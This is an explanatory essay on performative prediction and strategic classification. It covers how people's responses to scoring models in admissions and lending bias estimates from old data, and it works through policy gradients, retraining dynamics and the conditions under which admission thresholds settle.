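# Estimating the effect of a scoring model when the people it scores respond to it

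## Why old data mislead when people respond to a scoring model

A scoring model is a rule that turns a person's measured features into a number, the score, that an institution uses to make a decision. Colleges use such models to rank applicants, lenders to choose borrowers, and benefits agencies to find poor households. The people a model scores, its subjects, often know something about the rule, and many can change the features it measures. They retake a test, pay down a credit card, or leave a television off a household survey.

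This makes it hard to use past records to revise a scoring model. The records show how people with given features fared under the model in use at the time. Under a different model, the same people would have had different features, and the institution might have chosen different people.

### The order of moves

College admission makes a convenient example, and Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, build their analysis around it. A college scores each applicant by a weighted sum:

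score = β₁ × test score + β₂ × grades

The college announces the weights β, which are the model's parameters. Applicants, who also know last year's cutoff score, decide whether to pay for test preparation or take more advanced classes. They then submit their results, and the college computes their scores and admits from the highest score down until its places are full. Later it observes an outcome for each applicant, such as the number of months enrolled.

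An applicant's *raw features*, z, are the test score and grades that this person would have if nothing depended on them. The *reported features*, x, are what the college sees after the applicant responds. Moving from z to x takes time, money or effort, and this *cost of changing* features varies from person to person. The *best response* is the x that maximizes the applicant's expected benefit from the decision minus the cost.

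The *threshold* is the score above which the college admits. A college with room for a fixed share of its applicants has a *capacity constraint*, so its threshold is a quantile of the scores. If it has room for one applicant in five, the threshold is the 80th percentile. Applicants react to last year's threshold, s, but the college applies this year's, r. The two can differ, and they settle on a common value only under certain conditions. The college wants to raise the *policy value* V, the average outcome over all applicants, and β affects V both directly and by moving the threshold.

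Something close to this sequence happened in Chile, where applicants can see both the score formula and the matching algorithm, according to a World Bank blog post. Selective programmes used to rank applicants by school grades and a standardized test. Reyes describes a 2013 reform that added a third component, based on a student's standing relative to their own high school, to help students from disadvantaged schools. Concha Arriagada found that students responded by switching schools, and that the number of low-income students whom top colleges accepted rose by less than 1 percent. Anyone forecasting the reform's effect from pre-reform records would have assumed that every student stayed in the school listed there.

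Old data are sometimes more reliable than this. Sahoo and Wager contrast admissions with a Kenyan programme that subsidised anti-malaria bed nets and scored households on wealth, size and whether they had a child under ten. Few families would change any of these to get a subsidy, so records from before the programme remain a fair guide.

### The simplest best response

Suppose the benefit to a subject is the score itself, so that each extra point is worth the same, and suppose the cost is quadratic. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, use this version. The subject chooses x to maximize

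β′x − ½ (x − z)′ C (x − z)

where C is a matrix of costs. Its diagonal entries measure how hard each feature is to change alone, and its off-diagonal entries measure how changing one feature affects the cost of changing another. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives β = C(x − z): the subject keeps going until the last bit of change costs as much as it earns. Solving for x,

x = z + C⁻¹β

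Reported features x equal raw features z plus the inverse cost matrix times the weights β. When β is zero, nobody has a reason to change their features, so x equals z.

Suppose the test score is easy to change, with a cost of 4, and grades are hard to change, with a cost of 32. Björkegren and colleagues use these costs in one of their simulations. Suppose also that changing one does not affect the cost of changing the other. People then change each feature by its weight divided by its cost.

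| Weights (test, grades) | Rise in reported test score | Rise in reported grades | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.250 | 0.031 | 0.281 |
| 2, 1 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 1.031 |
| 1, 2 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.375 |

Doubling the weight on the test doubles the rise in reported test scores. The points that applicants gain from that rise quadruple, from 0.25 to 1, because the college multiplies twice the rise by twice the weight. Doubling the weight on grades likewise doubles the rise in reported grades and quadruples the points gained from it, but these amounts are much smaller. If studying for the test also made good grades easier to get, the off-diagonal entries of C would be negative, and a heavier weight on the test would raise reported grades too.

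Both assumptions are simplifications. The quadratic cost has a rationale that Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, illustrate with income: a second job will raise it a little, but a large rise is out of reach for most people. The linear benefit fits a cash payment that grows with the score better than it fits admission, which an applicant either gets or does not. For admission, Sahoo and Wager take the benefit to be the probability of clearing the threshold s, given that applicants control their results only imperfectly. Combined with the quadratic cost above, this gives

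x = z + φ(s − β′x) C⁻¹β

where x is now the result the applicant aims for, before luck intervenes, and φ is the bell-shaped density of that luck. The response has the same direction as before, but its size depends on how close the applicant is to the threshold. Someone who is nearly sure of a place, or has almost no chance of one, changes little. This is how s enters the behaviour of subjects, and why a shift in the threshold alters the data even when β stays put.

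### What a regression on old data gets wrong

The linear formula is enough to show the error. Suppose two applicants compete for one place and have the same grades and the same cost of changing them. One has no tutor, a raw test score of 1.0, and a cost of 4 for changing that score. The other has a tutor, a raw test score of 0.6, and a cost of 2. Assume that tutoring raises only the test score. Assume also that a regression on students who enrolled before the college announced any model shows ten months of enrolment per point of test score, and that this relation is exact. The untutored applicant would then stay for ten months and the tutored one for six.

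With both weights at 1, the untutored applicant reports 1.25 and the tutored one 1.10, so the college admits the untutored applicant. It now considers doubling the weight on the test. An analyst with the raw scores expects the untutored applicant's lead to grow from 0.4 points to 0.8. An analyst with the reports made under the current model expects it to grow from 0.15 to 0.30. Both conclude that the college will still admit the untutored applicant and that V will not change.

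Under the new weights, though, the untutored applicant reports 1.5 and the tutored one reports 1.6. The tutored applicant gets the place and leaves after six months. If we count zero months for the applicant the college turns away, V falls from 5 to 3. Feeding the new reports into the old regression would not help, because it would predict sixteen months for the student who stays six.

The mistake has a simple form for the average score, which determines how many subjects pass a fixed threshold. If costs do not interact and everyone has the same cost c₁ for the test, each unit added to the weight β₁ raises the average score by approximately the average raw test score plus 2β₁/c₁. Data from before the announcement omit the 2β₁/c₁ term. Data from the current model include half of it, because they reflect the response to the present weight but not the further response to a higher one.

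When places are limited, most of the harm comes from differences in how hard it is for people to change their features. If C, which measures this difficulty, were the same for everybody, all scores would rise by the same amount. The ranking would stay the same and only the threshold would move, though applicants would still have spent the effort. People's responses can also help the institution. Björkegren and colleagues simulate a case in which the people who can easily change their features are also the ones the institution wants, so their response makes the score more informative. An analyst who doesn't know how the difficulty varies with outcomes can't tell in which direction a forecast from old data will be wrong.

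Another of their simulations, with parameters they chose to make standard methods fail, shows how large the error can get. It has three features. The first is the best predictor and the easiest to change, and people with high values of it can change their features ten times as easily as the rest. An ordinary regression on data without incentives gives the first feature a weight of about 3 and has a mean squared error of 0.27 on such data. Once subjects respond, the error rises to 3,961. The linear formula accounts for most of this increase. People who can change their features easily raise the first one by about 31 units, which adds roughly 93 points to a score meant to track an outcome with a standard deviation near 3.

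The usual remedy is to refit the model on the new data. In the same simulation, the first refit has an error of 626 once subjects respond to it. If each refit uses the data from all earlier rounds, the error drops to 8.4 at the second refit but reaches 1.96 only after a thousand refits. The institution would have to announce each one and wait for subjects to respond. If each refit uses only the latest round, the weight on the first feature keeps swinging between high and low.

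### Where the idea comes from

Economists were the first to describe this problem. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast changes the activity it describes, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins its history of the subject with him. In the 1970s Charles Goodhart, discussing British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The economist Robert Lucas explained why in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People take the current policy into account when they choose how to act, so the parameters that describe their behaviour depend on that policy. He concluded that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can compare policies. Likewise, if a college's regression has predicted enrolment well for years under the same weights, that is no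 evidence that it can predict what would happen under different ones.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game. The institution publishes a rule, and the people it scores can then change their features at a cost. The institution looks for the rule that performs best after those changes. In the paper's example, the number of books in an applicant's home predicts success at school until parents learn that it counts and fill their homes with unread books. The institution in the game knows the cost function, which real institutions seldom do.

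*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses a *distribution map*, a function D that takes a deployed model β to the distribution of features and outcomes it induces, without specifying the mechanism. Strategic classification is a special case. There, each observation from D(β) starts as a person's raw features and outcome, drawn from the underlying population. The person's best response to β then replaces the raw features, and the outcome stays the same. The map also covers cases without any gaming. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The map assumes that deploying the same model twice induces the same distribution, which is doubtful where people take years to learn the rule.

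Old data are a sample from D(β) at weights the institution has already used, but the effect of a change depends on D at weights it has not used. A model can therefore look optimal on data collected under it and still be the wrong choice. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. A feature x is +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + βx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εβx, so the prediction itself changes the chance of heads. With μ and ε both at 0.2, repeated refitting settles at β = 0.25, where further refitting leaves β unchanged. The squared error there is 0.1875. It would be 0.1833 at β = 0.33, but the institution cannot learn this from data collected at 0.25 without some knowledge of how the chance of heads depends on β.

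In a February 2026 survey of the field, Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no work that had recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. The experiments they review use either invented distributions or real datasets to which researchers added a response they had designed.

Researchers can estimate the effect of changing the model in three ways. First, an institution can deploy different models in turn and compare the results. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) describes a similar method, in which a learner who does not know what subjects want proposes a new classifier each round and uses their responses to improve it. Second, the institution can keep one model but make small random changes to the weights or threshold for each subject, then regress outcomes on those changes, as Sahoo and Wager propose. Third, it can model the response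 by estimating the cost matrix C and computing the reports that any given β would produce, as Björkegren and colleagues did in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya.

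## Choosing which effect to estimate

Each of these methods estimates a derivative, the change in some outcome per unit change in β. Before choosing a method, an institution has to decide which outcome to measure, what stays fixed while β changes, and how long after the change to measure the outcome, since these decisions can reverse the sign of the derivative.

The choice of outcome largely determines who gets treated. Sahoo and Wager simulated a college that admits 30 percent of its applicants, using the records of 14,915 American students and assuming that richer students can raise their grades more cheaply. The best weights favoured richer students when the outcome was months enrolled. With an outcome that is higher for poorer students, the best weights favoured them instead, partly by counting good grades against an applicant. Neither outcome subtracts what applicants spend on tutoring,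 so a college that cares about that cost has to include it when it defines the outcome.

### A policy value with two thresholds

Sahoo and Wager write the policy value as a function of the weights and both thresholds:

V(β, s, r) = E[Y(W)], where W = 1 if β′X(β, s) > r, and W = 0 otherwise

X(β, s) is the applicant's report, and W = 1 means admission. Y(1) is the applicant's outcome if admitted, and Y(0) is the outcome if not. E is the average over all applicants. The weights β appear twice because they affect both what applicants report and how the college scores it. Last year's threshold s directly affects only applicants' behaviour, while this year's threshold r directly affects only the college's decision.

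If the college keeps the same weights for years, its threshold may settle at a value s(β) that stays the same from one year to the next, under conditions given in the next section. Applicants then react to the same threshold that the college applies, and the average outcome is the *equilibrium policy value*, V(β, s(β), s(β)). Sahoo and Wager maximize this value because a college may be unable to change its formula every year, and so needs one that performs well once the threshold has settled.

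A change in β affects all three arguments of this function, so the chain rule gives

dV/dβ = ∂V/∂β + (∂V/∂s + ∂V/∂r) × ds/dβ

with every term evaluated at s = r = s(β). The first term is the model gradient, the rest is the equilibrium gradient, and their sum is the policy gradient. With several weights, each gradient has one entry per weight.

Suppose the college puts slightly more weight on the test, keeps the threshold the same, and admits everyone who clears it, however many that is. The model gradient, ∂V/∂β, includes both the effect of applicants changing their reports in response to the new weight and the effect of the college using that weight to score them.

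The derivative ∂V/∂s measures how V changes when applicants hear that the threshold has risen but the college still applies the old one. Some who felt safe now study harder, and others decide that a place is out of reach and stop trying. The derivative ∂V/∂r measures how V changes when the college applies a higher threshold but applicants' reports stay the same, so only applicants at the margin lose their places. Per unit rise in r, V falls by the density of scores at the threshold times the average effect of admission on the outcomes of applicants there. The derivative ds/dβ is how far the settled threshold moves per unit change in the weights.

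An example with one feature shows how large the equilibrium gradient can be. Suppose the college uses only a test, with a weight of 1, and raw scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Everyone has a cost of 4 and the benefit is the score itself, so each applicant reports 0.25 more than their raw score. The college has room for one applicant in five, so it admits those with raw scores above 0.8, and its threshold for reported scores is 1.05. If each admitted student stays ten months per point of raw score, V is 1.8 months per applicant.

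Now the weight rises to 1.01. If the threshold stayed at 1.05, the college would admit 21.3 percent of applicants and V would rise to about 1.90. The model gradient is 10.4. But the college has no room for the extra students, so it raises the threshold to about 1.063. The same fifth of applicants get in, and V returns to 1.8. The equilibrium gradient is −10.4 and the policy gradient is zero, even though the model gradient alone would seem a strong reason to raise the weight.

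The two parts cancel exactly because a heavier weight on a single feature cannot change anyone's rank. Sahoo and Wager exclude such rescaling by fixing the length of β at one. With several features, a change in weights also reorders the applicants, and the two parts need not cancel. In their simulated admissions, a college that adjusted its weights by following the model gradient alone reached 5.10 months enrolled per applicant, while one that followed the policy gradient reached 5.95. When the outcome was a proxy for academic performance, the figures were 2.65 and 2.77.

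The equilibrium gradient is zero when the threshold is fixed and there is no capacity limit. If a lender approves every applicant who scores above a set number, and has enough money to fund them all, its threshold doesn't depend on β. Then ds/dβ is zero, and the model gradient is the whole effect.

### What a small trial leaves out

Economists had the same problem when they forecast the effect of tuition subsidies. They usually compared enrolment among people who faced different tuition and applied the difference to the whole country. Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, simulated a $500 increase in the subsidy in a model of the US economy of the mid-1980s. College attendance rose by 5.3 percent with wages held fixed, but by only 0.46 percent when wages could adjust. The additional graduates reduced the wage advantage of a degree, which offset most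 of the subsidy's effect on enrolment. The size of the gap depends on how strongly wages in the model respond to the supply of graduates.

Wager and Xu (2020), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, recast the example as a randomized trial. Let N(w, k) be enrolment when graduates earn a wage advantage w and college costs k. Researchers offer a subsidy p to half of a small group and compare the two halves. What they find, and what a national subsidy would do, are

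trial: N(w₀, k − p) − N(w₀, k)

national subsidy: N(w₁, k − p) − N(w₀, k)

where w₀ is the present wage advantage and w₁ the lower one that follows a national subsidy. The trial is too small to change anyone's wages, so its result overstates the effect.

Making the trial bigger doesn't solve this. A trial large enough to lower graduates' wages lowers them in both halves, so the drop cancels out when the halves are compared. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (Arkhangelsky and Rutgers, 2025) describes the same problem in admissions. When a subsidy brings more applications to a university with a fixed number of places, the cutoff rises for everyone, including applicants who got no subsidy. Comparing subsidized with unsubsidized applicants misses the harm that the higher cutoff does to both groups. Macroeconomists call this the missing intercept problem.

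The wage advantage plays the same role here as the threshold does in the policy gradient. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) gives a similar formula for markets, in which the indirect effect of a treatment depends on how far it moves prices and how strongly outcomes respond to prices. A trial on a few people can still be useful because it can recover the direct effect, but it is a mistake to treat that as the total effect.

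### How long to wait

The effect in the tuition simulations also depends on when one measures it. Heckman and colleagues found that enrolment rose very little, even in the short run, when students foresaw the fall in wages. If students instead expected current wages to last, the short-run rise was much closer to the one with fixed wages.

Applicants in Sahoo and Wager's model are of the second kind, because they react to last year's threshold. In the first year under new weights, the college still has to fill exactly its places, so r moves at once. Applicants have not yet seen the new threshold, so s does not move. The effect in that first year is

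∂V/∂β + ∂V/∂r × (change in r per unit change in β, with s fixed)

and the ∂V/∂s term is missing. Applicants react to the new threshold a year later, which moves the threshold again, and so on until it settles. The policy gradient compares the settled states before and after, and gives no weight to the years in between. For a college that rewrites its formula every second year, the first-year effect may be the more useful number.

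Some responses settle much faster than others. In Kehrenberg and colleagues' examples, drivers adapt to a new navigation system within hours, while borrowers may need years to learn what a lender's model rewards. For slow cases, they describe an extension of the distribution map in which each period's data depend on both the model and the previous period's data. The long-term risk can then be defined as the average loss after the data have stopped changing, which is the counterpart of the equilibrium policy value.

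### A second way to split the derivative

Researchers studying performative prediction split the derivative differently. They start from a loss, such as squared prediction error, and look for the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the model itself induces. They call this average the *performative risk*. It can be compared with V by setting the loss to minus the outcome, so that a lower loss means a higher V.

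Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, use the fact that β enters the performative risk twice, through the loss and through the data. Let L(β, b) be the average loss of model β on data that people produce in response to model b. Then

dL(β, β)/dβ = ∂L/∂β + ∂L/∂b, with both terms evaluated at b = β

The first term is the loss gradient on current data. An analyst can compute it from records of the present deployment by calculating how another model would have done on the same data. The second term is the effect of the shifting distribution, with the model held fixed while people's behaviour changes. An analyst cannot determine it from records of one deployment without further assumptions.

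The previous section's formula for the average score splits in this way. Applicants' response contributes 2β₁/c₁, of which half belongs to current data and half to the shift.

If D(β) describes the data after the threshold has settled, both splits add up to the same total, apart from the sign, but they assign the effects differently.

| Effect of a change in β | Split by threshold | Split by data |
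|---|---|---|
| The college scores the same reports with new weights | Model gradient | Current data |
| Applicants change their reports because the weights changed | Model gradient | Shifting distribution |
| Applicants change their reports because the threshold they react to moved | Equilibrium gradient | Shifting distribution |
| The college applies a different threshold | Equilibrium gradient | Some of each |

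The last row is split between current data and the shift because the threshold is a quantile of the scores. Rescoring last year's reports would move the threshold, which counts under current data, and applicants' new reports move it further, which counts under the shift. Most work on performative prediction has no equivalent of this row. As Sahoo and Wager point out, the usual set-up assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on what others do, which rules out competition for places.

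Mixing the two splits leads to errors. Adding the effect of the shifting distribution to the model gradient counts the response to the weights twice, while adding the equilibrium gradient to the loss gradient on current data leaves that response out.

Admission decisions raise a further difficulty, because an applicant's outcome jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Differentiating each applicant's outcome with respect to β and averaging the results therefore gives zero. The true effect on current data comes from the few applicants whom a small change in β moves across the threshold, so an analyst has to estimate it from them.

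### Why retraining solves a different problem

An institution that retrains on fresh data uses only the first term of the second split. At each round it picks the β with the lowest loss on the latest data, as if people would go on behaving as they do now. If this process settles, the result is a *performatively stable* model, which has the lowest loss on the data it induces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all models. In the biased-coin example, the stable model was 0.25 and the optimal model was 0.33. Unless β is at the edge of its permitted range, the loss gradient on current data is zero at a stable model, while the two terms sum to zero at an optimal one.

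Izzo and colleagues give a simple example. In this example and the next, z is an observed data point, not a raw feature. The loss is βz, where β lies between −1 and 1, and z is normally distributed with mean a₁β + a₀. The average loss of a model on its own data is a₁β² + a₀β. Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimum, −a₀/(2a₁). The stable point is where the average of z is zero, at −a₀/a₁, which is twice as far from zero as the optimum. With a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0.5, the optimum is −0.25 and the stable point is −0.5.

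| β | Average z | Loss | Gradient on current data | Effect of the shift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| −0.5 (stable) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.25 (optimal) | 0.25 | −0.0625 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

At β = −0.5, the average of z is zero, so every β would have had the same average loss on the current data, and those data give no reason to change β. But the loss there is no lower than at β = 0, and a small increase in β would reduce it once people respond to the change. Between −0.5 and −0.25, the gradient on current data has the wrong sign. At −0.4, for instance, it is 0.1, so following it would lower β, but the full derivative is −0.3, so the loss would fall if β were raised slightly.

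In this example, full refitting never reaches the stable point, β = −0.5. After a deployment at β = 1, the average of z is 1.5, so the refit sets β to −1, the lowest permitted value. The average of z then becomes −0.5, and the next refit sets β back to 1. The model alternates between these two values forever, with a loss of 1.5 at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = −1. An institution that takes a small step each round instead of refitting fully does reach the stable point.

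A shop setting prices faces a similar problem. If it assumes that customers will buy as much as they do today whatever it charges, raising prices will always look profitable. Izzo and colleagues simulated five goods whose average demand falls as their prices rise. Full refitting kept every price at the permitted maximum of 5, and small-step retraining led to prices that earned less than the best ones. How much worse retraining does depends on the case. Compared with small-step retraining, an algorithm that also estimates the shift reduced the loss by about 9 percent in their simulated spam filter and more than tenfold in a simulated linear regression.

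### When a stable model is good enough

Retraining does work under some conditions. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to β. Their condition has three ingredients:

- γ is the least curvature of the loss in β. A positive γ means that the loss always curves upward.
- M is the most that the gradient of the loss can change per unit change in the data.
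- ε is the most that the distribution of the data can move per unit change in β. They use the earth mover's distance, the average distance one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

Retraining converges if ε is less than γ/M, and each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εM/γ. If the loss also changes by at most K per unit change in the data, any stable model is within 2Kε/γ of any optimal one. So when people barely respond, a stable model is close to an optimal one. The loss βz is linear in β, so γ is zero and neither result applies.

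This bound can also be too loose to help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example where retraining converges to the worst possible model. The loss is −βz + ½β², with β between −1 and 1, and z always equals 0.75β. γ, M and K are all 1 and ε is 0.75, so retraining is sure to converge. A model's loss on its own data is −0.25β², which is lowest at −1 and 1 and highest at 0. Each refit sets β to 0.75 times its previous value, so an institution that starts at the optimum of 1 moves to 0.75, then to 0.56, and on towards 0, and its loss rises at every round. The bound puts the stable and optimal models within 1.5 of each other, but this rules out no permitted β, because all of them are within 1 of the stable model at 0.

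An institution might still aim for stability because it can check whether its model is stable. It collects data under its current model, finds the model with the lowest loss on those data, and checks whether the current model's loss is as low. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that optimality is harder to certify because it also depends on models the institution has not deployed. An institution with a stable model also doesn't need to keep retraining it.

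There is also an ethical argument. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits people as they are, from steering, which pushes them towards behaviour that gives a lower loss. In the coin example, moving from the stable model to the optimal one widens the gap between the two chances of heads from 0.50 to 0.53, which makes the coin easier to predict. A lender could gain accuracy in the same way, by charging risky borrowers so much that they are nearly certain to default. This objection is serious when the goal is accuracy, but has less force when the college's goal is to change an outcome such as months enrolled.

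A stable model does not always exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the distribution map often jumps when institutions act on a threshold, and a jump can leave no stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1, although one half is optimal. Even when a stable model exists, it can be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once εM/γ slightly exceeds 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

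Estimating the policy gradient involves comparing the current model with its near neighbours, which is enough to determine which way an institution should adjust its model. It requires neither a stable model nor a search through all possible models. A gradient of zero does not establish that the current model is the best one. In the example from Miller and colleagues, both parts of the derivative are zero at β = 0, the worst model in the range.

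## Checking that the threshold settles

A college can use the policy gradient only if its threshold settles. Whether it settles depends on how applicants respond to last year's threshold, because their scores then determine this year's threshold.

Part of this loop occurs in Chinese university admissions. Universities' minimum scores vary from year to year, and applicants consult earlier years' figures, according to Sixth Tone's *How Chinese University Admissions Became a No-Holds-Barred Arms Race* (2020). Applicants do this after the exam, when they choose where to apply, so the earlier minimums affect who applies to each university. In Sahoo and Wager's model, past thresholds affect applicants' effort instead.

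### The threshold as an iteration

Let P(β, s) be the distribution of scores when applicants respond to weights β and threshold s. Let q(P) be the quantile that just fills the college's places, here the 80th percentile. If the college keeps its weights, the threshold in year t is

s(t) = q(P(β, s(t−1)))

An equilibrium threshold s(β) is a fixed point of this iteration, where s = q(P(β, s)). On a graph of this year's threshold against last year's, it is a point where the curve crosses the diagonal. The curve might never cross or might cross several times, and even a single crossing is of little use if successive thresholds move away from it.

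The easiest starting point is the *mean-field limit*, where the population is so large that no single applicant affects the threshold and individual luck averages out.

### Why the response can jump

Sahoo and Wager illustrate the problem with an applicant whose raw score is 3. The college uses only one feature, with a weight of 1. Changing that feature by d points lowers the applicant's utility by 0.1d², and a place raises it by 1, so the applicant will raise the feature by up to √10, or about 3.16 points, to get a place.

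Suppose the applicant controls the result exactly. If the threshold is below 3, the applicant does nothing. If it is between 3 and 6.16, the applicant does just enough to meet it. Above 6.16, meeting the threshold takes more effort than a place is worth, so the applicant gives up and the score drops to 3. A tiny rise in the threshold can therefore lower this applicant's score by more than three points.

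Differences between applicants do not remove the jump. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) points out that a person's costs determine whether they move, but anyone who does move stops at the threshold. Such a population would produce a spike of scores at the threshold and a gap just below it.

Real scores seldom look like that. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite American credit scores from 2003, which were distributed smoothly across the whole range even though lenders commonly required 620 for a prime-rate loan. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the cutoffs, but this was because teachers raised scores that fell just short when grading. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed its grading.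 This evidence suggests that most people cannot hit a threshold exactly, but it does not establish how much luck is involved, which matters for what follows.

### How much noise is enough

Let σ² be the variance of the luck in Sahoo and Wager's model, which is normally distributed. With one feature and a weight of 1, the expected payoff and its derivatives are

U(x) = Pr(x + luck > s) − c(x − z)

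U′(x) = φ(s − x) − c′(x − z)

U″(x) = −φ′(s − x) − c″(x − z)

where c is the cost of the change and φ, as before, is the density of luck. If U″ is negative everywhere, the payoff has a single peak, which moves smoothly as s changes. The cost helps, because it subtracts at least α, the smallest value of c″. Luck can work against it. For someone aiming below the threshold, each further point adds more to the chance of admission than the last, so the payoff may have one peak near the raw score and another near the threshold. The applicant's choice jumps when the higher peak changes from one to the other.

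A normal density is steepest one standard deviation from its centre, where its slope has size 1/(σ²√(2πe)). The payoff therefore has a single peak if α exceeds this number, or equivalently if

σ² > 1/(α√(2πe))

This is the *smoothness bound*. In the example, the second derivative of 0.1d² is 0.2, so α is 0.2. Since √(2πe) is about 4.13, the bound is 1.21.

To find how the applicant's aim moves with the threshold, set U′ to zero and differentiate with respect to s:

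dx/ds = u/(1 + u), where u = φ′(s − x)/c″(x − z)

When the threshold rises, people aiming above it, who have a positive u, try harder, and people aiming below it, who have a negative u, try less. Above the smoothness bound, u is between −1 and 1, which makes dx/ds less than 1, so nobody raises their aim by as much as the threshold rises.

This is enough for a unique equilibrium. As s rises, every applicant's aim falls further behind it, so the share who miss it keeps growing and can equal 80 percent at only one value of s. Such a value exists because applicants barely change their features when the threshold is extremely low or extremely high. The next threshold is then close to the one that raw features would produce, so the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it.

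Convergence requires more. The gap between the threshold and its equilibrium is certain to shrink every year if dx/ds lies between −1 and 1 for everyone. The lower limit holds when u is above −½, so φ′ can be only half as steep as before, and the variance must be twice as large:

σ² > 2/(α√(2πe))

In the example, this *convergence bound* is 2.42. Between the two bounds, dx/ds can fall below −1 but cannot exceed 1, so if the threshold doesn't settle, it must alternate between high and low values. A high threshold discourages applicants from making an effort, which lowers the next threshold, and the lower threshold brings their effort back. Economists see the same pattern when farmers plant according to last year's price.

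Suppose every applicant is a copy of the one in the example, and the college has room for one in five. Starting from a threshold of 4, the iteration gives:

| Year | Variance 0.25 | Variance 1.5 | Variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 5.08 | 5.53 | 5.61 |
| 2 | 5.98 | 4.35 | 5.04 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 5.63 | 5.40 |
| 4 | 4.62 | 4.28 | 5.18 |
| 5 | 5.59 | 5.61 | 5.32 |
| 6 | 3.42 | 4.29 | 5.23 |

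With a variance of 0.25, there is no equilibrium. Applicants keep responding to the rising threshold until it passes about 5.4, when they all give up and it collapses. With a variance of 1.5, there is a unique equilibrium at 5.17, but the slope of the curve there is −3.7, and the threshold ends up alternating between 4.29 and 5.61. With a variance of 3, the slope is −0.65 and the threshold converges to 5.27.

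The bounds are sufficient but not necessary. If the same college admitted half its applicants, a variance of 1.5 would be enough. The threshold would go from 4.00 to 4.50, 4.62 and 4.63, and stay there. At that equilibrium, applicants aim exactly at the threshold, where a small change in s has almost no effect on effort. In a mixed population, the slope of the curve is a weighted average of the individual slopes, and applicants whose aims are close to the threshold count most. Some applicants can have slopes below −1 without preventing convergence.

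The bounds are also worst-case with respect to the weights, because α comes from the subject and feature for which change is easiest. With quadratic costs, one can replace 1/α with β′C⁻¹β, where C is the cost matrix of the subject for whom this expression is largest. The applicant in the example has a second feature that costs ten times as much to change. If the college put all its weight on that feature, the two bounds would be only 0.12 and 0.24. The model measures costs relative to the value of a place, so if a place becomes twice as valuable, α halves and both bounds double.

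Sahoo and Wager's admissions simulation falls between the bounds, with the same cost of 0.1 for test scores and a variance of 1.44, which they chose to make responses continuous. Their theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium in this simulation but not that the iteration reaches it, although spreading the weight over nine features makes convergence more likely.

### The other assumptions

The theorem requires costs that are smooth, smallest when the subject changes nothing, and *strongly convex*, meaning that their curvature is at least some positive α. These conditions rule out a fixed fee, such as the price of a preparation course, which could make the response jump no matter how much luck there is. They also rule out people who cannot change at all, but Sahoo and Wager expect that a more general proof could include them.

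Sahoo and Wager also assume, mainly for convenience, that there are finitely many types of applicant and that the noise is normally distributed. They conjecture that similar results hold with infinitely many types, and they expect other smooth noise distributions to work. It matters little whether the noise comes from applicants' imperfect control over their results, their imprecise understanding of the rule, or randomness in the college's decisions.

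The model also requires *interior responses*, meaning that nobody's best response lies at the edge of the possible range. A college can sometimes ensure this by making an exam harder. The assumption fits poorly when many applicants already have perfect grades.

The assumption that applicants react only to last year's threshold matters more. If they reacted to the average of the last two thresholds, an iteration started near the equilibrium would converge for any slope between −2 and 1. If they instead extrapolated the latest change, expecting a rise of one point to be followed by another, it would converge only if the slope were above −⅓. A college therefore needs to know how its applicants use past thresholds as well as how easily they can change.

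### When everyone can change equally easily

Applicants might also anticipate one another and ignore the past. *Strategic Ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) studies this case. Its applicants differ in skill but share one cost function, and a score is the product of skill and a function of effort. In equilibrium, no applicant can gain by changing their effort while everyone else's stays the same.

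Effort then leaves the order of admission unchanged. If one applicant finds a score worth reaching, a more skilled applicant can reach it with less effort and so will aim at least as high. The equilibrium is essentially unique. Admitted applicants work just hard enough that nobody below them would gain by matching their score.

Liu and colleagues illustrate their result with skills spread evenly from 0 to 2, scores equal to skill times the square root of effort, and a cost equal to effort squared. If a place is worth 1 and the college admits the top fifth, their formula implies that everyone admitted scores 1.6. The cost of effort equals the full value of the place for the applicant at the 80th percentile of skill and 41 percent of it for the most skilled applicant. Across everyone admitted, it averages about 65 percent, yet the competition doesn't change who gets in.

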